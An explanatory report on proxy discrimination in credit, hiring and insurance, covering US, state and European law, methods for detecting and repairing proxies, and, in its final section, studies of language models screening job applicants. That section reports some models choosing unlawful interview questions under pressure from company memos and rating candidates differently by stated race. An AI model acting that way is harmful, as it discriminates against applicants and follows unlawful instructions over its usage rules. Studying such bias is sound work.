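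Most lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their race, so officials have estimated it from surnames and addresses when looking for disparities. One of the FTC's objections is that this method is unreliable, especially for minorities. The objection has some merit, but without such estimates it would often be impossible to tell whether a lender's postcode rule had any racial effect, even an intended one.

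### What the states still forbid

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded with the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They insist that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate impact remains unlawful under federal and state law. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it warns companies in those states that existing ones will still be enforced.

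The attorneys general and the Office of Legal Counsel both say that looking at effects can "smoke out" well-disguised intentional discrimination, but the Office accepts looking at effects only for that purpose. They disagree about what should happen when a practice does unjustified harm without discriminatory intent.

Illinois has the most explicit law on postcodes. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions, or "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The statute does not define "proxy". An employer could argue that the word implies a purpose, and that a model which uses ZIP codes to predict commuting time is not using them as a proxy for race. But the ban on discriminatory effects does not require intent, so an employer who won that argument could still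 lose the case. The law does not apply to lenders.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with" a protected basis, regardless of the employer's intent. They prohibit using an automated system or a proxy that discriminates, so correlation alone does not make a criterion unlawful, and employers keep the usual defences. The regulations also make testing for bias, or a failure to test, relevant evidence. This leaves an employer that never checked for bias worse off than a lender in the same position under the CFPB's approach, which gives the lender less to explain.

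Colorado has gone furthest in insurance. A 2021 law covers outside consumer data, and models that use it, if the data correlate with race, sex, religion or another listed trait and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group. Using the data or models is unlawful if the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", such as the cost of claims. In effect, insurers may charge a group more only to the extent that its risk explains the difference. Whether risk explains such a difference is close to the question that ProPublica and Britain's FCA tried to answer about car insurance.

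Colorado's general AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law focused on notices, explanations and human review, which takes effect in January 2027. Colorado's existing civil rights laws still apply to decisions that companies make with software.

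Lenders have begun to challenge state rules with the federal government's argument. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association says lenders can avoid liability under the rule only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If a court agrees, the same reasoning could threaten similar laws elsewhere.

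### Neutral criteria chosen to help a group

After *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it became more urgent to determine whether an organisation may choose a neutral criterion because it will help a disadvantaged group. The Supreme Court struck down the use of race in university admissions and warned universities not to achieve the same result indirectly. It said they could still consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life.

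The Justice Department's July 2025 memo takes a strict view of intentional proxies. According to *Understanding DOJ’s New Guidance on Unlawful Discriminatory Practices*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the memo objects to "lived experience", geographic targeting, and asking applicants, in order to favour some groups, about obstacles they have overcome. The memo is not binding, and the firm questions how the last example fits with the Court's remark about applicants' own accounts.

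In support of this position, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that an organisation that picks a neutral rule in order to change the racial balance acts because of race, and that the people whom the rule excludes have suffered discrimination. The CFPB's definition also covers an intention to advantage as well as to disadvantage. The position is consistent, since anyone who thinks motive makes a postcode rule unlawful when a lender wants to exclude Black applicants needs a reason for ignoring motive when a university wants to admit more of them.

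Defenders find that reason in how the organisation treats each applicant. In the best-known case, Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020 and reserved places for the best pupils at each local middle school. The people who judged the applications did not know anyone's race. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%, while the Black and Hispanic shares rose. A group of parents sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the policy in May 2023. The court distinguished an intent to widen access from an intent to harm a group, and noted that Asian Americans made up about 49% of applicants and still received more than their share of offers.

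In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the appeals court's reasoning would let a school deliberately discriminate against any group that was doing well, as long as it did not go too far. This is a strong criticism of the comparison with the share of applicants, because an unfair rule can harm a successful group without pulling it below average. The objection is weaker against the distinction between motives, since a school can want to reach neglected neighbourhoods without wanting fewer Asian American pupils, even if it has a fixed number of places.

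Lending differs from school admissions here because, as some commenters on the CFPB's rule pointed out, credit is not a contest for a limited number of places. If a lender replaces a crude postcode rule with a better measure of income, it can approve more members of group B without refusing anyone else who is likely to repay. The objection that someone must lose is therefore weaker, though it still applies if the lender also tightens its cut-off or lends from a fixed budget.

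Frank Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes a test for courts that does not depend on motive. Under the Constitution, a government body that uses race must show that its method is "narrowly tailored" to a compelling aim. Fagan would call a decision tool narrowly tailored if no equally good tool has less total proxy power. When the tools differ in accuracy, lawmakers could cap proxy power and adjust the caps with experience. Plaintiffs would have to find the better alternative, as in the third step of the disparate-impact test, but only if they get access to data for testing.

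Access to the data is essential because a rejection letter gives an applicant too little information to design an alternative credit model. The test also has an advantage in the present dispute: a company could apply it without aiming for any particular racial balance, because it compares how much the inputs reveal about race, not how many people of each race are approved. But someone would still have to measure the link with race and choose a model because of it, and an official who thinks all such choices are race-based may not accept the distinction.

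### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European and British law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but not by intent. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral criterion that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains similar definitions. An organisation can try to justify indirect discrimination, but it generally cannot justify direct discrimination (age is the main exception).

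A well-meant and apparently neutral rule can be direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so when Mr James and his wife were both 61, he had to pay and she did not. The council had wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords ruled that pension age was itself a test of sex. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly that year about a Dutch employer that had refused to hire a pregnant woman. Only women can be pregnant, so the refusal was direct discrimination even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

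A district is harder to classify because its residents are rarely all from one group. In *CHEZ* (2015), the European court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that put its meters on poles six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that people in the district tampered with meters and connected themselves illegally. The height meant that residents could no longer read their own meters. Anelia Nikolova, who brought the complaint, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The court held that she could still complain because she suffered the same disadvantage from a measure aimed at the area.

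The judges left the final classification to the Bulgarian court but explained how to reach it. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. Relevant evidence included the company's remarks that mainly Roma made illegal connections, its failure to produce proof of the damage, and its application of the measure to everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with a meter. If the practice was only indirectly discriminatory, the company would have to show that no less drastic method would protect the network and that the harm to residents was not excessive.

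The court was less receptive in *Jyske Finans* (2017), about a Danish lender that demanded extra proof of identity from a Danish citizen because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. It ruled that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The lender's rule covered everyone born outside a list of European countries, so it did not single out one ethnic group. That distinction seems to make little difference to the customer, who faced extra checks because of where he came from, but the case makes it risky to assume that the court will treat every strong correlate of ethnicity as a proxy for it.

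Weerts and colleagues argue that some algorithms discriminate directly even though nobody intended to discriminate. They focus on inherent direct discrimination, where a criterion is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. If a proxy in a learned model meets their tests of capacity and use, the organisation could not defend the model by showing that it was accurate.

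On this view, Amazon's recruitment model would be hard to defend legally because it marked down the names of women's colleges. The pregnancy case suggests that a feature need not identify every woman, as long as nearly everyone it identifies is a woman. Ordinary verbs such as "executed" are a harder case, because only a combination of many could identify women well enough. The law has no agreed figure for how strong the combination must be. The proposal therefore works best for features that an ordinary judge could link to S without statistics.

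Any other criterion can still be challenged as indirect discrimination, and the claimant has to prove less than American officials now want. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that they did not have to explain the gap, only to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. The same principle would help someone rejected by a model that even its engineers cannot fully explain.

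### One postcode model under each law

Suppose the two groups in the invented town are ethnic groups. The lender's blind model refuses everyone in the South, but nobody chose the postcode for its link with ethnicity. The table also includes employers that screen job applicants with a similar model.

| Law | Decision | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US credit statute, as the CFPB reads it | Personal loan | Lawful |
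| US credit statute, if courts reject that reading | Personal loan | Lender must justify the postcode |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgage | Lender must justify the postcode |
| Title VII, as the Justice Department reads it | Job | Lawful if the postcode has any plausible link with the work |
| Illinois | Job | Probably unlawful |
| California | Job | Employer must justify the postcode |
| EU and British law | Loan or job | Organisation must justify the postcode as proportionate |

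When the lender has to justify using the postcode, the laws differ over who must address the alternatives. Under the traditional American test, the applicant would have to show that income or savings predict default equally well. Under European and British law, the lender would have to explain why such information would be inadequate. This would be especially hard to explain in the case of the 50 members of A who live in the South, whose recorded risk is only 8%. After *CHEZ*, they could complain as well, and Britain's Equality Act has included that principle since 2024.

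The model would probably not be direct discrimination in Europe. One in ten Southerners belongs to A, so living in the South is not inextricably linked to belonging to B. But if the lender's staff had kept the postcode because they thought B's members were unreliable, the model would be direct discrimination under the reasoning in *CHEZ* and disparate treatment under American law. An email showing that motive would be enough to make the model unlawful under every law in the table, even though its code and decisions would be the same.

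## How can a proxy be found and repaired, and at what cost?

Most tests for proxies compare a feature with S, so the tester must know which group each person belongs to. American lenders seldom know this, because although mortgage applicants can state their race, lenders generally have no record of it for other loans. The law does let them collect it to test themselves for discrimination.

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists who work on discrimination in American lending. Many of them estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a formula that combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of the area where they live. A paper from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had indicated that lenders could use the formula. This made it possible to test for discrimination, but it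 also gave lenders less reason to ask borrowers their race. Lenders have no established equivalent for most other traits, such as disability. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) explains that lenders are not allowed to use these estimates to decide who gets a loan.

Errors in these estimates can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. In the invented town, the blind lender refuses everyone in the South, and so refuses 90% of group B and 10% of group A, a gap of 80 points. Suppose an auditor guesses people's groups from their surnames and is right 80% of the time, whatever their group or area. The people labelled B will be 400 members of B and 100 of A. The lender refuses 74% of them and 26% of those labelled A, so the gap appears to be 48 points. If the auditor guesses from addresses instead and labels everyone in the South as B, the lender appears to refuse all of B and none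 of A, a gap of 100 points.

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) found that predicting race from surnames can seriously understate a model's racial disparity. In real data on American criminal defendants, some models had an apparent disparity of 0.02 when race was predicted this way, but over 0.10 when the defendants' recorded race was used.

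### Testing one feature at a time

Lenders often screen features by their correlation with S. Another common measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about S. Both measures average over everyone in the data, so they can miss a feature that reveals S for only a few people.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes looking for a feature's most revealing values instead. The test flags a feature if, in any region of its values, the share of people who belong to the group is at least

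T = BF·π/(1 − π + BF·π).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and BF (the Bayes factor) is the strength of evidence the tester requires. A BF of 19 means that the values in a region are 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. The formula multiplies the odds that a random person belongs to the group, π/(1 − π), by BF, then converts the result into a probability. With BF = 19 and π = 0.5, as in the invented town, T is 0.95.

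| Measure | Living in the South | Taking the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Share of these people who belong to B | 0.90 | 0.968 |
| Flagged at BF = 19 | No | Yes |

The postcode is a stronger proxy than the magazine by both correlation and mutual information, but the new test flags only the magazine. A rule based on the postcode excludes three times as many members of B as one based on the magazine, so the test is a poor guide to how much harm a feature could do.

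The new test is better at finding proxies that averages miss. In one experiment with synthetic data, a numerical feature revealed group membership only within a narrow band of values. Its correlation with the group stayed at 0.02 even when the group's share in one region reached 0.91. In a public census dataset, coming from the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than coming from China, India or Vietnam did. The test flagged those three countries and not the United States.

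Using BF also applies the same standard of evidence to small and large groups. If a lender instead flagged any feature with a group share of 0.95, it would need evidence of about 614 to 1 for a group that makes up 3% of the population, but only 4.75 to 1 for one that makes up 80%. With a threshold of BF = 19, the lender would flag a feature for the smaller group at a group share of 0.37.

The result depends heavily on the tester's choices. At BF = 9, the threshold in the invented town is 0.90 and the test flags the postcode too. The paper suggests using features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points for BF. That is practical, but a lender can ensure that all its existing features pass by setting the threshold just above them. The tester must also decide how finely to divide a numerical feature. The test would flag everything if each region contained one person,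 and nothing if one region contained everybody.

Estimating race can also understate a group's share of a region. If an estimator gives every member of the group a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region where the true share is 0.95 will have an average score of only 0.86. The paper corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 0.86 as well. This correction fails for postcodes when the estimate uses addresses. Suppose an auditor in the invented town gives every Southerner a 0.9 chance of belonging to B and every Northerner 0.1. The South's average score is then exactly right, but the correction would still lower the threshold to about 0.79, and the test would flag a postcode that should have passed.

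Nirek Sharma, who wrote the paper, works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. Sharma tested them on synthetic and public data, not on loan applications, and warns against reading the paper as a description of what Upstart does. This doesn't invalidate the formula, which anyone can check, but nobody without a commercial interest appears to have tried the method on a real credit model.

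Another test is to add S to the model and see how much a feature's weight changes, which helps show why the feature is useful. In the invented town, adding S cut the postcode's weight from 0.11 to 0.03. Huang and Hooker, who used this method on car insurance prices in Illinois, consider it stronger evidence than showing that someone could predict S from the inputs, which establishes only that proxy discrimination is possible. Colorado's insurance regulators have adopted the same approach, and the FTC used it in 2007 to study insurance scores.

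Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a similar check, which measures whether a variable still predicts default or early repayment within a single demographic group. In the paper's example, people called James and Mary might repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica, but only because they tend to be older, so the difference disappears among people of the same age. The postcode would probably fail this check because it loses most of its predictive power within each group, although it passes Sharma's test at BF = 19. A lender could reasonably run both tests, and should also count the people each feature affects, because neither test does.

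### Combinations of features

A model can contain a strong proxy even if every input passes on its own. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018), developed a way to search for such combinations in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ.

They define a component of the model as any sum

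P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where each α is between 0 and 1, so a component can include all, part or none of each term. A component is a proxy if it passes two thresholds. Its squared correlation with S must be at least ε, and its influence, Var(P)/Var(Ŷ), must be at least δ.

Suppose a model adds up nine inputs with equal weights, and each input is S plus independent noise with the same variance as S. Each input has a squared correlation with S of 0.5 and an influence of about 2%, so someone who checks them one at a time may see little to worry about. But the noise partly cancels out in the sum, which has a squared correlation with S of 0.9 and an influence of 100%.

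Nobody could try every possible set of α values, so Yeom and colleagues treat the inputs as arrows in space. The squared correlation between a component and S depends on the angle between their arrows, so they search for the longest component within a certain angle of S. An exact search can be very slow. A faster approximation can prove that a model contains no proxy above the thresholds, but it may raise false alarms.

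The method also lets a user exempt an input that has a good business justification. Yeom and colleagues tried it on two policing datasets. In one, exempting a single variable made the strongest proxy much weaker, which suggests that this variable explained much of the problem. Someone would still have to decide whether using the variable was justified. The method works only for linear models, and many lenders now use more flexible ones.

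Most lenders' own checks are simpler. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Staff may not put red variables in a model, must investigate yellow ones, and can freely use green ones, which have a clear and defensible link to credit. Lenders sort the variables by judging whether each one seems relevant to creditworthiness and measuring its correlation with protected traits.

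Intuition is a weak basis for such a list. Gillis used Boston mortgage application data to predict which borrowers were Black, and found that the ordinary application variables predicted this more accurately than ZIP codes did. A lender could therefore put ZIP codes on its red list and every other variable on its green list, and its model would still have most of the same information about race.

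### Deleting or adjusting a feature

The usual repair is to delete the flagged feature. Gillis tested this with a hypothetical lender, using the Boston applications and simulated defaults. Removing race and the ten inputs most correlated with it reduced but did not eliminate the gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers. The gap shrank partly because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone more similar scores.

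That loss of detail can hurt the people the deletion was supposed to help. If the lender in the invented town deleted the postcode and had no other inputs, it would assign everyone the average recorded risk of 11.5%. With a cut-off of 10%, it would refuse all 1,000 applicants. Gillis makes a similar argument about lists of approved inputs. A lender restricted to traditional credit data could not take on-time rent payments into account, even though doing so would help people with little borrowing history.

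Sharma's paper proposes adjusting the feature so that it reveals less about S. For example, a long credit history can reveal that a borrower is old. Treating all histories above a certain length as the same would hide the oldest borrowers' ages but still distinguish new borrowers from experienced ones.

The general method trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction from each person's other features. The lender adds this correction to the original value. Training penalises both large corrections and regions of the adjusted feature where one group is concentrated. The lender needs data on S to train the adjuster, but not to apply the adjuster afterwards.

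Sharma tried this on Californian census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. The test flagged having little education as a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race" at the low setting of BF = 3, but would not have done so at BF = 19. The table gives accuracy as AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks people at random and 1 for one that ranks them perfectly.

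| Version of the education feature | Largest group share in any region | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Blurred with random noise | 0.149 | −0.0004 |
| Deleted | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjusted education feature kept about three-quarters of the original's contribution to accuracy. Adding enough noise to hide the group equally well eliminated that contribution. The original contribution was small, however, since deleting education lowered AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. In synthetic data, adjusted versions of flagged features that were strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of the originals' contribution.

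These results may make the repair look more effective than it is. The correction depends only on the person's other features, which the prediction model also receives, so a sufficiently flexible model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original feature. This may partly explain why the model keeps so much of its accuracy. Sharma acknowledges that features that pass the test individually can still reveal S together, and relies on separate checks for disparate impact to address this.

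### Training with S, then averaging it out

Another repair corrects the weights without changing the features. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes proxy effects but loses less accuracy than banning the contentious variables. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2022) used a similar approach to develop a "discrimination-free premium" for insurance, which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) discusses.

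The engineers first train a model on all the data, including S. To score a new person, they calculate the risk that the model would predict if the person belonged to each group in turn, then average the results:

score(x) = Σ r(x, s)·P(S = s).

Here r(x, s) is the predicted risk for someone with features x in group s. The average uses the same mix of groups for everyone, wherever they live. A blind model in effect uses a different mix for each area, which is how the postcode becomes a proxy for the group.

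In the invented town, a Northerner's risk is 5% if they belong to A and 15% if they belong to B. The two groups are the same size, so the averaged score is 10%. For a Southerner, the risks are 8% and 18%, and the average is 13%. The difference between the areas is now three points, which is the postcode's own effect in the original formula. The magazine's weight falls to zero, because it has no effect on risk once the model includes people's groups.

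| Model | Score in North | Score in South | Gap between the average scores of A and B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, with postcode | 6% | 17% | 8.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Trained with S, then averaged | 10% | 13% | 2.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Postcode deleted | 11.5% | 11.5% | 0 | 6.3 points |

The last column is the root-mean-square difference between people's scores and the recorded risk for their group and area. Averaging is less accurate than the blind model but more accurate than deletion, as Pope and Sydnor's argument implies. If the records exaggerate B's risk, though, some of the difference counted here as error may bring scores closer to the true risk.

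Averaging removes the distortion, but the South still ranks as riskier than the North. A lender that refuses anyone with a score above 10%, or above any other cut-off between the two scores, will refuse everyone in the South, as the blind lender did. Averaging therefore works much better for prices than for yes-or-no decisions. A lender that charges for risk would cut the difference between the areas from 11 points to three.

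The Markup explains that people with similar features will pay similar prices under this method, but that the groups can still pay different amounts on average. Andreas Tsanakas, one of the actuaries who developed it, opposes forcing each insurer to equalise those averages. Insurers have different mixes of customers, so each would have to adjust its prices differently, and the same person could get very different prices for no obvious reason.

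An insurer may lose money if it is the only one to adopt averaging. If it charges for risks of 10% in the North and 13% in the South, and a competitor with a blind model charges for 6% and 17%, the Northerners will go to the competitor. The first insurer will be left with the Southerners, who have a 17% risk but pay for 13%. The Markup describes a study of the French car insurance market that found consumers were better off overall when every insurer had to use methods of this kind.

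The method also needs data on S, though not for every customer. The Markup describes a proposal to train a neural network on data from only some policyholders. Insurers could offer them discounts for disclosing their protected characteristics. Prince and Schwarcz would require firms to collect such data and use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

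A lender can also compare whole models and choose one with a smaller gap between groups and about the same accuracy. Some lenders told Black and colleagues that they train thousands of versions with different inputs and settings, then pick the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best.

Most people who described their methods relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time and retrain the model. One engineer said this no longer works. The earlier example with nine inputs shows why. Removing any one input lowers the sum's squared correlation with S only from 0.90 to 0.89, so each input would look unimportant in a drop-one analysis.

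People inside these companies argue mainly about how much accuracy to give up. The law does not set a figure, and business managers usually have the final word. Some lenders accept no loss at all. One specialist described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another reasonably asked why lenders that let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it would not accept the same loss to reduce a racial disparity.

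Proxies are also harder to find and repair because many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build the models, so that nobody can put it into one. A separate team runs the tests, and at some lenders the builders may not see the results. One engineer said that the builders would hear only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its builders an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can use it, because running it 150 times could indirectly reveal the demographic data.

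Reducing a gap for one group can widen it for another. An engineer described the comparisons as a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, but most published methods handle only two or four groups.

Even a thorough search helps only if it tries to reduce the right gap. One lender compared the gap between groups in its model's predictions with the gap in their past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if the predicted gap was no larger. In the invented town, that lender would find nothing wrong, because the recorded gap is 12.4 points and the blind model's is 8.8.

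The interviews took place before the CFPB dropped its effects test. Several participants said fear of regulators, especially of their regular inspections, was the main reason companies did this work. If they are right, the better methods may now spread more slowly, even if they perform well.

### Is training with S itself unequal treatment?

Averaging and adjustment both require engineers to use S when building the model, and some lawyers regard that as a form of the discrimination the methods are supposed to prevent. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that people in the industry do not think they can factor demographics into building a model, even to reduce discrimination. John Yinger, who proposed in a 2002 book that mortgage models control for race, says in The Markup's article that including race is disparate treatment, but leaving it out probably causes disparate impact.

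The objection has practical consequences. When the lender in the invented town adopts averaging, the score of a Northerner in group A rises from 6% to 10%, although the recorded risk for such people is 5%. If the lender prices by risk, that person pays more because of a calculation that used ethnicity.

Defenders reply that the finished model does not receive S, so two applicants with the same features always get the same score. A better reply is that the low score of 6% already depended on ethnicity. Northerners, including the 10% who belonged to B, got it because 90% of their neighbours belonged to A. Averaging removes this benefit of living among the favoured group without setting a target for either group, and the groups' average scores still differ.

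That argument is weaker for methods that choose a model because of its results for each group, yet some companies find those methods easier to accept. One engineer's legal department approved a search that measured disparities only after each model had been trained, because it kept the demographic data separate from the model. This distinction is easy to audit, but it does not match the moral objection well, since a company that picks one model out of a thousand because of its results by race has taken race into account.

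Black and colleagues reject the view that demographic data must stay out of model development altogether, but Sharma's paper says that nobody has definitively established whether using it this way is lawful. Public opinion is another obstacle. The developers of HunchLab, a predictive policing system, considered using race to control for racial inequality in its recommendations but decided against it because they thought they could never explain it to the public.

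Using S in the decision itself can also reduce a disparity if a feature means different things in different groups. Gillis simulated a lender that knew whether applicants had been to college, in a world where colleges discriminated against minorities. The lender's model predicted more similar risks for the two groups when it received race as an input. Such a model gives different scores to people with the same qualifications, so it is harder to defend as equal treatment than averaging is.

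### Judging results instead of inputs

Gillis thinks policing inputs is a mistake, which she calls the "input fallacy". Excluding S achieves little if the remaining data can be used to predict it. In the Boston data, the other variables predicted whether applicants were older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and their marital status with an AUC of 0.90. Excluding proxies requires defining them, and nobody has agreed on a definition. Restricting models to approved inputs also makes them less accurate. Oxford Law Blogs' *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (2020), which summarises an earlier version of her argument, also applies the criticism to statistical methods that neutralise S.

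She proposes that regulators test outcomes. Once the lender had settled on its model, the regulator would apply it to a set of hypothetical borrowers, which the regulator could keep secret so that the lender could not tailor the model to them. The regulator would then check whether similar borrowers from different groups got the same terms, and whether the model had widened or narrowed disparities compared with earlier practice.

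Both comparisons depend on a choice that cannot be made from the data. If a regulator in the invented town accepted area as a legitimate difference, it would compare Southerners only with other Southerners and find that the lender refuses all of them, whatever their group. Otherwise, it would find that the lender refuses 90% of B and 10% of A. Gillis acknowledges that deciding who counts as similar is a moral question, but argues that under her test regulators must at least answer it openly.

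The choice of baseline matters just as much. The blind lender looks like an improvement over a lender that used S and refused all of B and none of A. Gillis therefore suggests raising the standard over time. Her main precedent is an analysis by Upstart that the CFPB reported in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Those figures are for applicants as a whole, so they do not show whether the gap between groups narrowed.

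Gillis's criticism of deletion is convincing, although her evidence comes from simulated defaults. Her case against neutralising S is convincing if the repair is mainly meant to reduce disparities, but not necessarily if it is meant to stop the use of proxies. In the invented town, averaging stops the postcode from standing in for the group, but it may not change who gets a loan.

Checking only outcomes can also miss a proxy. Yeom and colleagues imagine a racially biased policing model that its makers "repair" by arbitrarily lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged race until the two groups' averages match. A regulator looking only at averages would approve the model, even though it would still be unfair to the people whose scores had not changed.

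An outcome test also needs data on S, so errors in estimated race affect it as much as they affect any test of inputs. Its main advantage is that it covers the whole model, including combinations of features that nobody thought to check. When it shows a gap, the lender still has to examine the inputs to work out what to change.

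## What happens when the criteria are written in plain language for an AI model?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever someone types. An employer can use one to sort applications without choosing features, collecting past decisions or setting weights. A manager can paste in a job advert and 50 CVs and ask for the best five, and a landlord can do the same with letters from prospective tenants. The typed request then serves as the design criteria, so setting them takes no technical skill.

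The request also leaves most of the rule unwritten. To score "a good cultural fit" on a traditional scorecard, someone would have to decide what counts towards it. A language model infers the meaning from patterns in its training text, and two models may infer different meanings. An applicant's CV can also reveal race or sex repeatedly, through the name, colleges, clubs, career gaps and turns of phrase. Amazon's recruitment model had to learn such clues from the company's old CVs, whereas the training text of a general-purpose model already contains them.

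### Requests that name the group

There is little evidence on the simplest case, in which someone tells a current model to reject every applicant of one race, sex or religion. In the closest large experiment, *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) gave 18 models a list of 200 interview questions, including 50 that they classed as unlawful under American federal law, such as "Are you pregnant?". Each model had to choose 25 questions for a particular job. If a model chose at random, 25% of its questions would be unlawful on average.

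When the models had only a description of the job, at most 6.6% of the questions any model chose were unlawful. The researchers then added a memo from inside the company. In one version, a manager wanted to know about candidates' home life and health. In another, the company's insurer required candidates to have no pre-existing medical conditions, which comes close to an open instruction to exclude disabled people. With the insurance memo, 41.7% of the questions chosen by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were unlawful, compared with 0.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. A memo that presented the topics as company policy raised the unlawful share for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from zero to 63.4%, or about 16 of the 25 questions.

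Anthropic's Opus 4.7 showed no measurable change under any of the memos. Newer models were not always better, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash chose fewer unlawful questions than its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. Human resources professionals who did the same task also gave in to the policy memo. Their share of unlawful questions rose from 1.2% to 11.6%, and half of the models did worse than that. Choosing an unlawful question is not the same as rejecting an applicant, however, and the models had little room to object because they could reply only with question numbers.

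How readily a model refuses also depends on the trait. *FairCoder* (2025), which tested models through programming tasks, found more refusals overall when the task involved race than when it involved gender. The rates varied widely: QwenCoder refused 86% of the tasks about race and leadership, while Llama 2 refused 12% of those about race and emotionality. In HireWatch, models chose each question about disability or genetic information roughly three times as often as each question about race or colour, although memos that ask about health would encourage this anyway.

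There is some evidence that models act on biased instructions. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) had Llama 3 predict whether offenders would commit another crime and measured more bias when the prompt maliciously targeted a group.

Developers publish rules about what their models may be used for, but a model may not follow them consistently. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) tested models with risky requests in categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku had the highest average refusal rate, 89%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro usually refused requests in the category of automated decision-making, but was less reliable for decisions about eligibility for education. The benchmark reflects the policies and models of 2024, so an employer would need to check a developer's current usage policy to know what it forbids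 today.

### Neutral-sounding wording

Several of the unlawful questions that models chose most often in HireWatch sounded practical, such as those about childcare arrangements, religious holidays or the need for "reasonable accommodation", the American legal term for adjustments that let a disabled person do a job. This is weak evidence that models treat questions about a stand-in for a trait more leniently than questions that name the trait, because the researchers did not write matched pairs of direct and indirect questions.

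Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the language of "cultural fit" more systematically. They wrote 20 pairs of job adverts. One advert in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six models small enough to run on an ordinary computer then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to candidates who differed only in their stated race.

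| Candidate's stated race | Average score, inclusive advert | Average score, "cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Scores fell further for candidates who are not White under the "cultural fit" wording, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty. But White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds of advert. The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given everyone else. The models may have given that advantage simply because the advert said such candidates were welcome.

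The result was different when the models played a job-seeker and rated their own interest in the job. With "cultural fit" adverts, the average rating was 6.88 for Black job-seekers, 7.42 for White ones and 7.45 when the researchers left out race. So how the same phrase affects different groups can depend on the model's task. The experiment does not show what happens when a model has to guess a candidate's race, as it would with most real CVs.

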